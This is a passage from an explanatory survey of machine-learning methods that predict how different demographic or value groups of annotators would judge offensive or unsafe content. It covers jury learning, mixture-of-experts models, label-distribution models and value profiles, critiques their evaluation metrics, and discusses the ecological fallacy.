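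Eighteen moderators from Discord and Reddit chose their own juries, and the analysis used 16 of these because two moderators had misread the "Other" option. Each moderator looked at sample comments, then filled twelve seats by gender, race and political affiliation. The share of non-White members was 2.9 times as high on their juries as among the dataset's annotators, and the share of non-binary members was 31.5 times as high, while the shares of liberals and conservatives were nearly the same. Thirteen of the 16 moderators said they were aiming for diversity or equal representation, and ten gave priority to the groups that the sample comments targeted.

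The 14% of classifications that changed were mostly close calls. Two randomly chosen annotators disagreed 46% of the time on the comments that flipped and 37% of the time on the others. But some of the 14% probably comes from the change of model and not the change in the mix of people, because the comparison was between the moderators' juries and the standard classifier, instead of jury learning with the dataset's usual mix.

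The method does not stop a developer from packing a jury. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that organisations publish the composition of their juries so that the people affected can object.

### Writing the annotator's description into the input

Jury learning needs someone to choose the jury, and that person may not realise whom a comment insults. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) automates the choice. It also avoids using an embedding for each annotator, which would require the developer to track who gave each rating.

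Their system puts a description of the annotator, written in ordinary sentences, before the comment. It might describe a White woman aged 55 to 64 with a bachelor's degree and no party allegiance. It also includes her answers to a short survey about which kinds of site she uses, whether anyone has targeted her with toxic comments, and whether she thinks such comments are a problem. A language model called RoBERTa takes this text and the comment as input and predicts her rating. The idea was that a model trained on a lot of text already associates these words with certain experiences, which it can't do with an arbitrary category code.

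A second language model, GPT-2, uses only the text of the comment to predict which group or groups the comment targets. The program then looks for annotators whose descriptions match, and RoBERTa predicts their ratings. These predictions are used to estimate how the targeted group, which has the most at stake, would rate the comment.

Fleisig and colleagues used the same toxicity data as jury learning, and the same measure of error:

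| Information given to the model | Error on individual ratings |
|---|---|
| Comment only | 0.88 |
| Comment and annotator ID | 0.92 |
| Comment and demographics | 0.79 |
| Comment and survey answers | 0.79 |
| Comment, demographics and survey answers | 0.69 |
| Comment, demographics, survey answers and ID | 0.74 |

Including annotator IDs made the predictions worse, although information about individual annotators had been jury learning's biggest advantage. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that an ID has no meaning that a model could have learned from language. Jury learning, by contrast, gave each ID its own embedding, which could be adjusted during training to represent that person.

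The drop from 0.79 to 0.69 may partly reflect the model recognising individual annotators, so it isn't clear evidence of what groups think. Fewer than 9% of the distinct combinations of demographics and survey answers belonged to more than one annotator, so the full description nearly identifies the person. If the model had seen other ratings by that person during training, it could have learned their habits without an ID.

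For annotators who belonged to the group that a comment targeted, the error on individual ratings fell from 0.89 to 0.73, and the error on their average rating from 0.76 to 0.59. Comments that the targeted annotators had found at least somewhat offensive were the hardest to predict, and the error on these fell from 0.96 to 0.80, which is still most of a step on the rating scale.

Identifying which groups a comment targeted was less reliable. On 100 comments that Fleisig and colleagues checked by hand, GPT-2 named exactly the right groups 58% of the time and at least some of them 81% of the time. The system would therefore predict the judgments of the wrong people for roughly one comment in five. A third of the groups it missed were racial ones. A platform could use such predictions to choose which comments a human moderator reviews, but it would be rash to let them replace the moderator's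 decision.

The survey answers have a practical advantage, because people may be reluctant to tell a crowdsourcing company their sexual orientation, and in some countries doing so would be dangerous. Race, the kinds of social media a person uses and whether they think toxic posts are a problem gave an error of 0.79, as good as the full set of demographics. The results for models with one attribute each are harder to interpret. Several, including the one with gender, had errors of about 1.0, well above the 0.88 for the comment alone. Adding an uninformative sentence shouldn't raise the error that much, so training was probably unstable and small differences between these models mean little.

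### Networks that divide the work between groups

In the 2022 and 2023 systems, every annotator's prediction passes through one shared network. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, argued that such a network can't easily specialise in how particular groups judge. Their model, DEM-MoE, is a mixture of experts. The "experts" are small networks inside the larger one, and a component called a gate decides which of them handle each prediction. It works as follows:

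1. The model joins the embeddings of the text, the annotator and the annotator's demographics into one long list of numbers, x.
2. The gate gives each expert j a weight pⱼ that depends on x.
3. The two or three experts with the largest weights process x, and the model adds up their outputs, h = Σⱼ pⱼ fⱼ(x).
4. A final layer turns h into a predicted rating.

The model has as many experts as there are demographic groups, but nobody assigns an expert to a group. Training encourages the experts to specialise by penalising the model when it relies on only a few of them, when their outputs are similar, or when different subgroups use the same experts. Another penalty pulls the embeddings of annotators and groups towards a common centre. Like the ten extra votes in the example, this penalty has more effect when there are fewer ratings.

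Xu and colleagues compared DEM-MoE with five other models, including jury learning, a text-only classifier and a Llama language model they had fine-tuned on annotators' descriptions. They used five datasets, four of which appear in earlier sections. In the fifth, 589 people read excerpts from doctors' conversations with prostate cancer patients, imagined being the patient, and rated how the doctor communicated. They compared the models' errors on individual ratings, averaged within demographic groups.

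| Dataset | How DEM-MoE did |
|---|---|
| Toxicity (Kumar and colleagues) | Best for every attribute |
| Offensiveness (POPQUORN) | Best for every attribute except race |
| Doctors' communication | Best for every attribute except gender, where it tied with the best |
| Politeness (POPQUORN) | Tied with the best for gender and education |
| Safety (DICES-350) | Behind the fine-tuned Llama |

According to Xu and colleagues, the experts help when people disagree a lot and their attributes predict how they will disagree. On the safety ratings, the attributes predicted little, and two experts handled nearly everybody. The simpler approach of giving Llama a description in words worked better there. No model performed best everywhere, so a developer would have to test several on the data at hand.

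Jury learning often came second, but it did much worse on the toxicity ratings, the data Gordon and colleagues built it for. The way Xu and colleagues split the data may explain this. In the other four datasets, 85% to 92% of the annotators in the test had also contributed training data, but in the toxicity data only 40% had. Jury learning got most of its accuracy from what it learned about individual annotators, and it can't learn anything about someone who has never rated anything. DEM-MoE gives all new annotators the same default embedding, so only their demographics set them apart. That makes the toxicity comparison the closest of the five to a test of what a model has learned about groups, and DEM-MoE's win there its most relevant result. But when Xu and colleagues averaged the predictions into one score per comment, DEM-MoE did only about as well as the other leading models.

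It is also uncertain whether the experts explain DEM-MoE's results. Xu and colleagues point out that some larger models did worse, so size alone can't account for the results. But jury learning, the design most like theirs, has about 0.5 million trainable parameters compared with DEM-MoE's 2.5 million, so a jury model of equal size would have been a fairer comparison.

Groups with few ratings remain a problem for any of these designs, and Xu and colleagues tried to fill the gaps with model-generated ratings. They used sociodemographic prompting, which means asking a language model to answer as a person with stated attributes would. The best of the four models they prompted, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, predicted offensiveness (an error of 0.78 against 0.82) and toxicity (0.93 against 1.05) more accurately than always guessing the dataset's average, but predicted politeness less accurately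 (0.93 against 0.85).

Adding the invented ratings to the training data improved DEM-MoE's predictions for offensiveness and safety, but not clearly for politeness or doctors' communication. Ratings from randomly chosen personas helped more than ratings from personas picked to cover a range of views. If the invented ratings helped by supplying missing perspectives, the personas picked for range should have helped more, so the benefit may have come just from having more data.

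### Reading a fall in error

A fall in error may not show that a system has learned how people differ, though researchers interpret it that way for each of these systems. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) splits each prediction into a baseline, which is how the crowd as a whole would rate the item, and a shift for the person's demographics. Adding demographic attributes made the baseline estimates more accurate, even though the crowd's average doesn't depend on which person the model is asked about.

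One plausible explanation is that raters' attributes help a model interpret its training data. Suppose the five people who rated a comment all happened to be strict. A model trained without their attributes will overestimate how bad the comment is, whereas a model trained with them can put some of the severity down to the raters and judge the comment more accurately. This can lower the error without making the model any better at distinguishing one group's view from another's.

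Researchers also disagree about whether demographic attributes improve predictions. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) found that they did on toxicity data where a 2023 study had found no improvement. The four main systems predict one answer per simulated person, so a developer who wants the full range of answers within a group has to reconstruct it from many predictions. Some newer models estimate the label distribution directly.

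## Predicting the whole spread of judgements from demographics and values

A label distribution gives the share of a stated population that would choose each possible label for an item. For the comment in the running example, which offends 25% of group A and 90% of the smaller group B, the distribution is 38% "offensive" and 62% "not offensive". A simpler model might output only the majority label, or a disagreement score such as the chance that two randomly chosen people would disagree (2 × 0.38 × 0.62, or 47%).

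Each of these outputs makes some different comments look the same:

| Comment | Group A says "offensive" | Group B says "offensive" | Majority label | Chance that two people disagree | Share saying "offensive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 90% | Not offensive | 47% | 38% |
| 2 | 38% | 38% | Not offensive | 47% | 38% |
| 3 | 62% | 62% | Offensive | 47% | 62% |
| 4 | 2% | 2% | Not offensive | 4% | 2% |

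Comment 1 has the same majority label as comment 4, which hardly anyone minds. Comments 1 and 3 have the same disagreement score, though most people object to only one of them. Comments 1 and 2 have the same label distribution, so telling them apart requires a separate distribution for each group. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) warns that a single pooled distribution may not represent any of the subpopulations inside it.

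A disagreement score is still enough for some tasks, such as deciding which items need more annotators. Wan, Kim and Kang (2023) predicted such a score in *Everyone's Voice Matters* by giving a language model the text and a description of the annotators.

### Scoring a predicted distribution

Suppose a model predicts 25% "offensive" for a comment where the right figure is 38%. The Manhattan distance adds the gaps across labels, which gives 0.13 + 0.13 = 0.26. The worst possible score is 2.

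For ordered scales, researchers often use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move and how far. If everybody rates a reply 2 out of 6 for sarcasm, predicting 3 for everybody gives a distance of 1, and predicting 6 gives a distance of 4. The Manhattan distance would give both predictions the worst score.

A third measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is Σ p × ln(p/q), where p is the observed share for each label and q is the predicted share. It is about 0.04 for the prediction of 25% and about 1.1 for a prediction of 1%. It therefore heavily penalises a model that predicts a near-zero share for an answer many people give.

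All three compare the prediction with the labels an item happened to get, and small panels are noisy. If five people rate the 38% comment, a model that predicts exactly 38% still has an average Manhattan distance of 0.34 from the panel's answers. With 66 ratings, the average number in DICES-990, the distance falls to about 0.10. *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025) describes the winning entry in a contest on predicting disagreement. The entry scored 0.42 on an irony dataset with about five labels per item, against 0.52 for always predicting the most frequent label. Some of that 0.42 is probably sampling noise, though the noise is smaller on items that people mostly agree about.

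### LSLD: from written values to a spread of probabilities

Parappan and Henao (2025), in *Learning Subjective Label Distributions via Sociocultural Descriptors*, built a model called LSLD for two-way judgements such as "safe" or "unsafe". It works as follows:

1. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, reads the item and writes two values that might lead someone to call it safe and two that might lead someone to call it unsafe.
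2. A sentence encoder turns each of the four values into a list of 384 numbers, and the program averages the lists.
3. The program adds a short learned list of numbers for each of the annotator's attributes.
4. A small neural network, with one hidden layer of 20 units, turns all this into the probability that a person with those attributes would call the item unsafe.
5. Repeating this for every annotator gives a spread of probabilities for the item.

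The network receives only the averaged values, not the item's own text. Averaging also discards which values went with which vote, since swapping the "safe" and "unsafe" pairs would give the same average. The written values still seem to help a little. In a test on part of DICES-990, the AUC was 0.76 with them and 0.74 with an embedding of the text instead. (AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen "unsafe" judgement than to a randomly chosen "safe" one, so guessing would score 0.5.) But with one value per side instead of two, the AUC was 0.71, lower than with no values at all. These results all come from a single split of the data.

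LSLD always gives people with identical profiles the same prediction, so two women of the same race, age group, education and country get the same probability even if they disagree about a conversation. Parappan and Henao acknowledge that this limits how well it can predict individuals. But using profiles also lets it make predictions for people who have never labelled anything.

The experiments don't really test that ability, because they held out items rather than people. The DICES-990 attributes allow 120 different profiles for 173 annotators, so many profiles probably describe only one or two people. The full descriptions in Fleisig and colleagues' system have the same problem.

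The training loss has three parts:

loss = cross-entropy + λ₁ × KL divergence + λ₂ × size of the attribute embeddings

The cross-entropy is large when the model gives a low probability to the label an annotator chose. The KL divergence compares the item's observed rate of "unsafe" labels with a rate derived from the predictions. The last part pulls the attribute embeddings towards zero, a form of partial pooling. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the second and third parts.

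Parappan and Henao compared LSLD with several models, including the rating predictor from Fleisig and colleagues' system and the design with a separate head for each annotator:

| Measure | Model | DICES-990 | DICES-350 | D3CODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | LSLD | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| | Fleisig and colleagues' predictor | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| | Separate heads | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Calibration slope (ideal: 1) | LSLD | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
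| | Fleisig and colleagues' predictor | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| | Separate heads | 1.04 | 1.03 | 1.08 |
| Correlation with each item's observed rate | LSLD | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| | Fleisig and colleagues' predictor | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| | Separate heads | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.46 |

LSLD had the highest AUC, or tied for the highest, on every dataset. On DICES-350, it tied with a version of the separate-heads model that also used demographics. An AUC of 0.65 is still a weak basis for predicting a particular person's judgement. The better correlation with items' overall rates may only reflect better estimates of the whole crowd, as in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*.

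Parappan and Henao also used LSLD to predict the majority label in each of 14 subgroups in DICES-990, and report that it outperformed the other models. To get a subgroup's label, they keep the middle half of the predicted probabilities for its members and call the item "unsafe" if most of these exceed the subgroup's average rate of "unsafe" judgements across all items. This cut-off is odd because, if a group calls 30% of conversations unsafe on average, a conversation with predictions around 35% would count as "unsafe" even though about two thirds of the group would call it safe.

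They use the same procedure for the population as a whole, keeping the middle half of the predictions to limit the influence of extreme ones. In the two-group example, the middle half comes entirely from group A, and the extreme predictions are group B's.

### Would a perfect model pass the calibration test?

The slopes near 1, seemingly LSLD's most impressive result, don't measure calibration in the usual sense of predicted probabilities matching observed frequencies.

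Parappan and Henao adapted the test from Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon's *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (2018), which checked forecasts of numbers such as a shop's daily sales. A sales forecast can give a range of possible figures, and the true figure should fall inside the 90% interval about 90% of the time. In the LSLD version, the range is the spread of predicted probabilities across annotators, and the share of annotators who called the item unsafe serves as the true figure. The test takes 13 intervals centred on the median prediction and counts how often the observed share falls inside each one. A line fitted to the results should have a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0.

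But the spread of probabilities across people is not a forecast of their average. If a model has the two-group comment exactly right, with 80 predictions of 25% and 20 of 90%, the observed rate is 38%. An interval covering the middle 60% of predictions or less contains only 25% and so excludes the observed rate, while any wider interval runs from 25% to 90% and includes it.

If every comment were like this one, the narrower intervals would contain the observed rate 0% of the time and the wider ones 100% of the time. With 13 evenly spaced intervals from 5% to 95%, the fitted line would have a slope of about 1.5 and an intercept of about −0.35. **A model with exactly the right subgroup probabilities would fail.**

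A perfect model could also fail because its intervals contain the observed rate too often. If people's true probabilities were spread symmetrically, their average would equal the median, and even the narrowest interval would nearly always contain the observed rate, apart from sampling noise. So a perfect model's score depends on how people's probabilities are distributed.

The test also can't detect whether the model has given the right probabilities to the wrong people. Moving the 90% predictions from group B to 20 members of group A would leave every interval unchanged. The separate-heads model, which has no demographic inputs, had slopes between 1.03 and 1.08.

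The exact model would pass an ordinary calibration check, because 20 of the 80 judgements it predicted at 25% were "offensive", as were 18 of the 20 it predicted at 90%. A model that predicted 38% for everybody would also pass. Kuleshov and colleagues make the same point about a forecaster who always predicts the average, and they want forecasts to be sharp (as definite as possible) as well as calibrated. Checking calibration separately within each group is more useful here. The model that predicts 38% for everybody would fail that check, because Group B said "offensive" 90% of the time.

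The KL part of the loss has a related problem. LSLD derives a rate from its predictions by calculating the share that exceed the item's observed rate. For the exact model, 20 of the 100 predictions exceed 38%, so the loss compares 20% with 38% and adds a penalty even though every prediction is right. The penalty would disappear only if 38 predictions exceeded 38%, which would require the model to give 18 members of group A probabilities that are too high. Averaging the predictions instead would give 38% and no penalty.

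This may also help explain the good slopes. If training removed the penalty completely, the share of an item's predictions above its observed rate would equal that rate. An item with an observed rate of 38%, for example, would have 38% of its predictions above that rate and 62% below. If observed rates were also evenly spread between 0 and 1, 90% of items would have their rate inside the middle 90% of their predictions, 50% inside the middle 50%, and so on. The slope would then be 1 even if the subgroup probabilities were wrong.

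Removing the KL part lowered the slope from 1.00 to 0.89 and the correlation with observed rates from 0.73 to 0.63 in the test on part of DICES-990, so the KL part helps, though exactly how is unclear. The count uses a step so steep that only predictions within about a thousandth of the observed rate appreciably affect training. The exact model would incur the penalty without being changed by it.

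### DisCo and DiADEM

Weerasooriya, Ororbia and colleagues (2023) introduced a predecessor of LSLD, DisCo ("Distribution from Context"), in *Disagreement Matters*. They define the true answer for an item as the distribution of labels that a population of annotators would give if asked. The dataset holds only a small sample of those labels.

DisCo takes an item and an annotator and predicts three things: the label this annotator would give, the distribution of labels the item received, and the distribution of labels the annotator gives across all items. Learning the two distributions helps the network use evidence from related labels, since it is hard to tell from a single label whether the comment was harsh or the annotator was strict. For a new item, DisCo makes a prediction for every annotator in its training data and averages them.

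DisCo predicted the distribution of labels better than its strongest rival on three of seven sets of labels, as measured by KL divergence (lower is better). The rival method pools the labels of items with similar label patterns. Weerasooriya and colleagues suspect that this pooling helps most when there are many possible labels, because a few annotators can't represent the full range. The rival had a lower divergence on an emotion dataset with 28 labels (0.71 against 1.09), while DisCo had a lower one on a dataset with four labels about whether a post was meant to offend (0.55 against 0.99).

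DisCo identifies annotators only by number and doesn't use their demographics. If their attributes were available, a developer could average DisCo's predictions by group, as with the separate heads.

Sawkar, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *LPI-RIT at LeWiDi-2025*, replaced the numbers with sentences describing each annotator's age, nationality, education and so on. They had entered the original DisCo in the contest, where it did worse than always predicting the most frequent label. The new version beat that baseline on all three datasets they tried. On sarcasm, its Wasserstein distance was 0.87, compared with 1.17 for the baseline and 1.45 for the original.

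It is hard to attribute this improvement to the demographics, because Sawkar and colleagues also changed the text encoder and the loss and didn't test the changes separately. One of the datasets had only four annotators, so a description of a person's age and nationality probably identified that individual. The new version still recognised only 116 of 803 ironic cases, up from 92.

*Learning Who Disagrees* (Shetty, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2026) presents DiADEM, a network that learns a separate representation for each demographic attribute and a weight for how much that attribute matters. It combines the numbers representing the annotator with those representing the item, both by placing them side by side and by multiplying them. Multiplying makes it easier for an attribute to matter a lot for one comment and hardly at all for another. An extra loss term penalises the model for misjudging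 how much an item's labels vary.

DiADEM outperformed prompted language models and other neural networks on DICES and on VOICED, a dataset about political offence. On DICES, its predictions of disagreement had a correlation of 0.75 with actual disagreement. That is a good result for finding contested items, but this measure of variation has the same weakness as the disagreement score in the table of four comments, because it is equally high when 38% of people object and when 62% do.

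Race and age had the largest importance weights on both datasets. Shetty and colleagues conclude that these are the most influential demographic factors in disagreement. That may be true, but learned weights are weak evidence for it. Doubling an attribute's weight and halving its other numbers can leave the predictions unchanged, unless training fixes their scale. When two attributes are correlated, a network can also put the weight on either. And a ranking of attributes doesn't show how much any of them explains. Removing race from the model and measuring how much worse the predictions got would be more convincing.

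### Value profiles

Two people of the same age and race may disagree because one cares most about free expression and the other about preventing harm. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tried to describe such differences directly. One language model uses some of a person's past ratings to generate a value profile, a short description of the values that might explain those ratings. A second model uses the profile to predict the probability of each answer the person might give to a new item.

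To compare profiles with other information, Sorensen and colleagues measured how much each kind reduced the model's average loss on new ratings:

information = loss when told nothing about the person − loss when told something

In the two-group example, the best possible model has an average loss of 0.66 with no information about the annotator and 0.51 when given the annotator's group, a reduction of 0.15. In the real data, demographics gave a much smaller and statistically insignificant benefit, except on a survey of American political opinions, where party affiliation was a strong predictor. Past ratings gave the most information. Profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro kept over 70% of that information on the four largest datasets.

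The people in the test had contributed no training data, so this is better evidence about strangers than LSLD's experiments. However, the benefit depended on having a capable model write the profiles. On DICES, profiles written by two smaller models gave no significant benefit.

Sorensen and colleagues then sorted people into clusters that shared a profile. For DICES, two clusters kept 60% of the information in past ratings and predicted answers better than country did. One profile described high tolerance for offensive language and the other sensitivity to potential harm. With four clusters, the members of each came almost evenly from every demographic group. This is consistent with DiADEM's weights, since race and age can be the most useful demographic attributes and still explain little. In the political survey, by contrast, the clusters closely followed ideology.

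The DICES clusters raise doubt about whether these profiles describe values at all. Someone who calls almost everything unsafe will get a profile about sensitivity to harm, and it will predict their next answer well. But the profile may only be presenting a habit, such as clicking "unsafe" when in doubt, as a value. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that several sets of values could explain the same ratings and that the profile's writer may pick one arbitrarily. They suggest letting people edit their own profiles, which would also help with the privacy problem of a company guessing at someone's beliefs.

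A developer can estimate the label distribution for a new item by predicting an answer for each of many profiles and averaging the predictions. In one test, Sorensen and colleagues used 100 profiles per item to predict how often two annotators would agree. The predictions correlated positively with observed agreement but explained less than 20% of its variation. Each item had only around five ratings, so the observed figures were noisy too.

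The contest entry by Sorensen and Choi skips the profile and puts the person's past ratings straight into the language model's input, along with their demographics. It then averages its predictions for the people who rated the item. They tested what happened to the predicted distributions when they removed either kind of information:

| Information about each annotator | Irony (Manhattan) | Sarcasm (Wasserstein) | Paraphrase (Wasserstein) |
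|---|---|---|---|
| Past ratings and demographics | 0.42 | 0.75 | 1.20 |
| Past ratings only | 0.43 | 0.75 | 1.17 |
| One past rating and demographics | 0.45 | 0.85 | 2.27 |

Removing most of the past ratings hurt performance more than removing the demographics, which made almost no difference. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes the runner-up, which also predicted each annotator's answers from their past answers and then combined the predictions. None of these contest datasets was about toxicity or safety, so demographics might matter more in those areas.

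### Calibration within value groups

Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, attach values to individual judgements rather than to people. The same person might object to one comment out of fairness and to another out of loyalty. Their model, MC-STL, can form value groups by clustering the reasons people gave for their labels, by using an expert list such as the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten universal values, or by falling back on demographics.

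The model adds an embedding for each value group to the text's embedding before predicting a label. The loss again includes a KL part, now for each group, and derives rates from predictions using LSLD's counting method. The calibration test is much better. Within each group, it sorts the predicted probabilities into ten bins and compares them with how often people gave the label. It would pass the exact model from the two-group example and fail the model that predicts 38% for everyone.

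On DICES-990, with 14 demographic groups, MC-STL had an average calibration slope of 1.02 and an AUC of 0.76. A version of Fleisig and colleagues' predictor had a slope of 1.07 and an AUC of 0.73, so the gain in calibration was small. The gain over training on majority labels, which gave a slope of 0.74, was larger. With Schwartz's values on a dataset of moral judgements, MC-STL had a slope of 0.98, while majority-label training had a slope of 0.42, a sign of serious overconfidence. When Parappan and Henao trained the model on clustered reasons and tested it on Schwartz's values, it was well calibrated for common values but still poorly calibrated for rare ones, which had little data.

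MC-STL also scored highest on a measure of alignment with minority opinions, but that measure is easy to inflate. For binary labels, it is the probability the model gives to the answer that most annotators rejected, so a model could raise its score by overestimating the minority's share.

The bigger difficulty is that, when the groups come from clustered reasons, MC-STL needs as input the annotator's reason for the judgement it is about to predict. Someone who has explained why a comment is cruel has already judged it, so the explanation may reveal the judgement. For a new comment, a developer would have to choose a value and use the model to predict how a person applying it would respond. That could be useful, but to get the distribution of views in a population, the developer would also need to know how many people would apply each value to that comment.

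### What each method needs to know about a person

| Method | Information needed to predict someone's judgement |
|---|---|
| DisCo | The person's labels in the training data |
| LSLD and DiADEM | Demographic attributes |
| Value profiles | Several past ratings, or a profile the person writes |
| Sorensen and Choi's contest entry | Past ratings, with demographics optional |
| MC-STL | A reason for the judgement, a value label or demographic attributes |

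Some developers may not want to store a full set of attributes for each annotator. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, model disagreement between and within groups using only group membership, which they consider less invasive than detailed information about individuals. They report better toxicity detection at the group level.

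Past ratings predict individuals' judgements better than demographic attributes do, but attributes are easier to scale up to a population. A developer can weight LSLD's predictions using census counts of groups such as women over 50, but censuses don't record traits such as tolerance for offensive language. To estimate a public's label distribution from value profiles, the developer would have to collect ratings from a representative sample of that public, which is the kind of survey the model was supposed to make unnecessary.

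## How much group membership says about a person's judgement

Demographic attributes are convenient, but their value depends on how much people in the same group resemble one another when they judge a text.

Inferring an individual's view from the group's average is the ecological fallacy. Jury learning simulates individuals to avoid this mistake. *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) used American literacy data to show that such an inference can get even the direction of a relationship wrong. People born in the United States were slightly more likely to be able to read (a correlation of 0.118). But states with a larger share of native-born residents had lower literacy (−0.526), because immigrants tended to settle in states where most people could read.

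Annotation data are rarely that misleading. More often the groups do differ, but by too little to help much in predicting any one member's judgement. Suppose 1,000 people over 50 and 1,000 younger people read a comment, and 45% of the older group and 35% of the younger group find it offensive. A ten-point gap in samples this large is very unlikely to be chance. But most people in both groups did not find the comment offensive, so the best guess for any one person is "not offensive", whatever their age. That guess is right for 60% of the people, and knowing their ages doesn't improve it.

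Knowing a person's age group slightly improves a prediction of the probability that they will object. A model that predicts 40% for everybody has an average squared error of 0.24, and one that predicts 45% for one age group and 35% for the other has an error of 0.2375, about 1% lower. But if the developer wants to know what share of the over-50s object, the overall figure of 40% is five points off, and using that age group's own rate removes the error.

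In the running example, where a comment offends 25% of group A and 90% of group B, group membership explains 29% of the variation in people's answers. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found much smaller shares in D3CODE, POPQUORN and DICES. No single demographic attribute explained more than 6.2% of the variation in judgements of the same item, and in DICES none explained more than 1.7%. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups, while overall agreement was between 63% and 71%.

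A small share of explained variation can correspond to a large gap between groups. When two groups are the same size and their rates are equally far above and below 50%, a gap of g between them explains g² of the variation. An explained share of 6.2% therefore corresponds to a gap of about 25 points, such as 37.5% against 62.5%. That gap would matter to a platform, but a model that used the exact group rates to predict individual answers would still be wrong for more than a third of the people in each group.

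### Adding groups to a model of individuals

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether knowing an annotator's group improves predictions of that annotator's labels. They used labels from 5,002 annotators in Kumar and colleagues' toxicity data, about 22 per annotator. They started with a model that gave each annotator a separate head on a shared network, then inserted a layer for each group between the network and the heads. A prediction for a 30-year-old passed through the shared network, then the layer for ages 25 to 34, then that person's own head. They did this separately for gender, age, education and sexual orientation.

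A control version of the model had the same layers and group sizes, but its annotators were assigned to groups at random. Extra layers can improve a model whatever they represent, because they add parameters, so the fair test is whether the model with true groups outperforms the control.

| Annotators | No group layers | True groups | Shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
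| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 59.4 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Some college, no degree | 58.7 | 59.4 | 60.0 |
| Non-binary | 56.3 | 56.8 | 58.0 |

(Scores are F1, averaged over the toxic and non-toxic labels.)

True groups brought no significant gain over either alternative. For 18-to-24-year-olds, true age groups raised the score by a point, but random groups raised it by slightly more, so the gain is not evidence that age matters.

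The experiment has a narrow scope, as Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge. Every annotator already had a head trained on their own labels, so the experiment tested whether group membership adds anything to what can be learned from those labels. The group-only version of jury learning, which did improve on a standard classifier, had no such individual information. The 2023 models also used one attribute at a time, and the effect of being a man might depend on a person's education.

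### Known annotators and strangers

Orlikowski and colleagues returned to the question in 2025, this time testing combinations of attributes with a larger language model. Their five tasks covered offensiveness, politeness, chatbot safety, and the intimacy and sentiment of tweets, with 147,297 labels from 2,614 annotators in all. They fine-tuned Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, to predict each annotator's label from the text alone, or from the text preceded by the annotator's race, age, gender and education, by an arbitrary ID number, or by both. They trained every version 30 times to average out random variation between training runs.

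The experiment tested how well the model could predict the way annotators in its training data would label new texts and, separately, the labels of annotators it had no data on.

| Added to the text | New texts, known annotators | New annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | Better on all five tasks | Hardly any change |
| ID number | Much better | Hardly any change |
| Both | About the same as the ID alone | Hardly any change |

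Demographic details barely improved the model's predictions for people who were not in its training data. We wouldn't expect an unfamiliar ID number to help, but demographic details should have helped if the model had learned how groups tend to judge offensiveness. For example, it could have applied what it learned from older women with degrees to another older woman with a degree.

Orlikowski and colleagues suspected that models had been using the attributes to identify individual annotators. In the offensiveness data, 17 annotators were White women in their fifties with a college degree, but only one was a White non-binary person aged 35 to 39 with a graduate degree. If that person rates nearly everything "not offensive at all", the model can learn to give that answer whenever the profile appears. It will then predict the same person's other ratings well, but any pattern it appears to have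 found among non-binary graduates will be based on that one person.

To test this, they compared annotators with unique profiles to annotators with the most common profiles. Adding attributes produced large gains for those with unique profiles but no consistent gain for the others. If the model had learned real group patterns, annotators with common profiles should have benefited most, since those profiles had the most data.

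The researchers mention that people with rare profiles may instead have had more distinctive experiences that shape their judgements. That could be true of some of them, but it should also have led to some gain on new annotators, and there was hardly any. Both results fit the explanation that a rare profile helps the model identify an individual annotator. This may also account for part of the gains that Fleisig and colleagues reported, since few of their annotators shared a full description.

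The failure on new annotators is weaker evidence about people than about these models. A model needs data from many members of a group to learn the group's pattern, and the offensiveness task had only 183 annotators for training and the safety task only 86. Suppose people in a group differ in how often they say "unsafe", with a standard deviation of 20 points. The average of 20 members will typically miss the group's true rate by about 4.5 points, however many conversations each of them rates. A real gap of five points would be very hard to learn from that sample. But small samples can't fully explain the failure, because attributes didn't help on the sentiment task either, which had 1,036 annotators for training.

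### The case for richer profiles

*Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, by Zhang and Çöltekin, used the same toxicity data as the 2023 study and reached the opposite conclusion. They attribute the earlier result to heads trained on too few labels. That explanation is reasonable, since everything a group layer learns still has to pass through a head trained on about 17 labels. They also argue that single attributes are too coarse, and use seven or more at once.

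Their method turns an annotator's full set of attributes into a learned list of numbers. Training makes two people's lists more similar when they give the same comment the same label, and less similar when they disagree. The model then uses the list and the text to predict a label. On hate speech it reached an F1 score of 0.73, against 0.61 for separate heads and 0.42 for a text-only model. On toxicity the scores were 0.65, 0.54 and 0.49.

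Most of the advantage on hate speech depends on the choice of text encoder. The text-only score of 0.42 came from Sentence-BERT. With two other common encoders, BERT and RoBERTa, the text-only model scored 0.70 and the new method 0.71. On toxicity the advantage also shrank, but it was still three or four points. Some of the remaining gap could come from a difference in training labels. All the models were tested on predicting individual labels, but the text-only model was trained on majority labels, while the demographic models were trained on individual ones.

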